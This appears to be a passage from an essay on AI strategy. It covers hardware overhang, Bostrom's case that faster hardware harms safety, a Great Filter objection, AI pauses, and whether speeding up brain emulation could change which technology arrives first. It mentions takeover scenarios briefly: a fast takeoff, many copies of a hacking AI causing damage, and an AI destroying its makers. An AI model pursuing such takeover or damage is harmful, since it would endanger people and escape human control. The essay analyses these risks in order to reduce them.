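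De novo AI has turned out to be closer to the hardware-limited case. In 2010 Sandberg and Shulman found the link between better hardware and better AI fairly weak in many fields, but language models have since improved largely because developers used more computing power. Progress has been visible for years, as they would have predicted for AI limited by hardware. But the first capable systems have not been rare, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. If one copy needs 16 high-end GPUs, the chips that existed in January 2026 could have run more than 900,000 copies, compared with about 750 human emulations. An AI company can therefore have a large overhang on the day it finishes training, even if a shortage of chips delayed the training.

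The danger of an overhang depends partly on whether AI can keep improving itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people relies on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth. If he is right, an overhang is less likely to produce superintelligence within days or weeks. It would still allow many copies of an AI to run at once, and a hundred thousand copies of an AI that is good at hacking could do great damage even if none became more intelligent.

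### Is faster hardware bad for safety?

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad. It brings machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. It lets developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they are building, which describes machine learning fairly well. It also makes a large hardware overhang more likely, which could lead to a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff might have the benefit of leaving one group in charge instead of many rivals, but people would have less time to respond and would find it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could get. Cheap hardware would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected those to be less careful.

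The leading AI companies have so far increased their spending even faster than chips have improved, so a few very rich organisations still train the most powerful systems. The point about small projects has therefore not held up well yet, but it may matter more if that spending levels off.

Kenzi Amodei objected to Bostrom's conclusion with an argument from the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of any civilisation spreading between them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be very hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations like ours. AI that took over and spread through space would be visible, and we see none, so the usual cause is probably something other than AI. Amodei concluded that we should worry more about the other dangers we face before AI arrives, which makes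 slowing hardware progress less attractive.

The argument is clever but not very convincing. Other members of the reading group pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet, and that the known alternatives do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation. The hard step may also be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life.

Amodei's other objection is that the benefits of faster computers are hard to foresee, so nobody could list in advance what people would lose under a policy of slowing them down. Bostrom thought that computers were already good enough for most of the ways they could help people communicate and make decisions, but people in the 1960s could have said the same and would have been wrong.

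Whether speed is good also depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might save those people from ageing and disease. That person should become more cautious once long lives look likely, because each person would then lose more years of life in a catastrophe.

Bostrom's worry about hardware applies to plans to pause AI. If governments stopped companies from training new models for ten years but let chips keep improving by 49% a year, a dollar would buy about 54 times as much computing power when the pause ended. Researchers would have had ten more years to work on safety, but the next systems could arrive much more abruptly. A pause that also limited chip production would avoid most of this problem, but it would slow medicine, science and everything else that uses computers.

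### Can anyone change the order?

Differential technological development means trying to bring safer technologies forward and hold dangerous ones back. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The 2023 workshop on emulation was an attempt to put this strategy into practice. Foresight Institute listed three conditions for success: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and doing so must not create other serious risks or ethical problems.

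If current AI forecasts are even roughly right, the first condition no longer holds. The second was always doubtful given the resources available. Participants voted on which projects to support, and the winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 in seed money. The second-placed project, which aimed to emulate a very simple set of neurons and check that the emulation had captured a memory, needed at least $550,000 for its early stages.

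Speeding up emulation could go wrong even if it were well funded. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours is unsure whether doing so would be good overall, and warns that emulated people, who would not age or die, could help make a set of values or a totalitarian government permanent. Emulations would also probably be conscious. Robert Long, a researcher who spoke at the 2023 workshop, called them an easy case for moral concern because they would be so similar to us. Modellers would probably make many faulty versions before a good one, and some of the faulty ones might suffer.

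A more careful plan to lower the risk of neuromorphic AI would speed up only the parts of emulation that help other routes least. Eth proposed better neural probes, and Byrnes's argument supports mapping the brain first and modeling how neurons learn later. But leaving the models until last would raise the risk from emulation itself, because that order gives the least warning. Laboratories would already have detailed scans and ever cheaper computers, so if someone then found the missing model, emulations could appear suddenly and in large numbers.

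Sandberg and Shulman recommended the opposite if AI seems to be stuck for want of an insight. In that case, they argued, it would be better to push emulation forward while hardware still limits it, because a gentle transition soon might be safer than a violent one later. They would even have welcomed insights from brain research that set off AI development early, which the 2011 workshop wanted to avoid. The disagreement is over whether time to prepare is worth more than a gradual start. Sandberg and Shulman's 2010 advice was reasonable for a world in which AI had stalled, which has not happened.

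Bostrom also thought promoting emulation made sense only under certain conditions. It is more attractive to someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI by themselves, who worries less about neuromorphic AI and the second transition, and who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The condition about timing is now the hardest to believe. If one route is decades ahead, even a large effort to speed up the other will rarely change which comes first.

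Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that emulation comes first at 1%. Suppose a huge programme tripled it to 3%. Under the invented figures used earlier, the total risk of catastrophe is 14.5% if emulation comes first and 20% if de novo AI does, so the programme would lower the overall risk by about 0.1 percentage points. That benefit would vanish if the programme also made neuromorphic AI just over one percentage point more likely to come first. Research that cut the risk from de novo AI from 20% to 19% would lower the overall risk about nine times as much as the programme would without that side effect.
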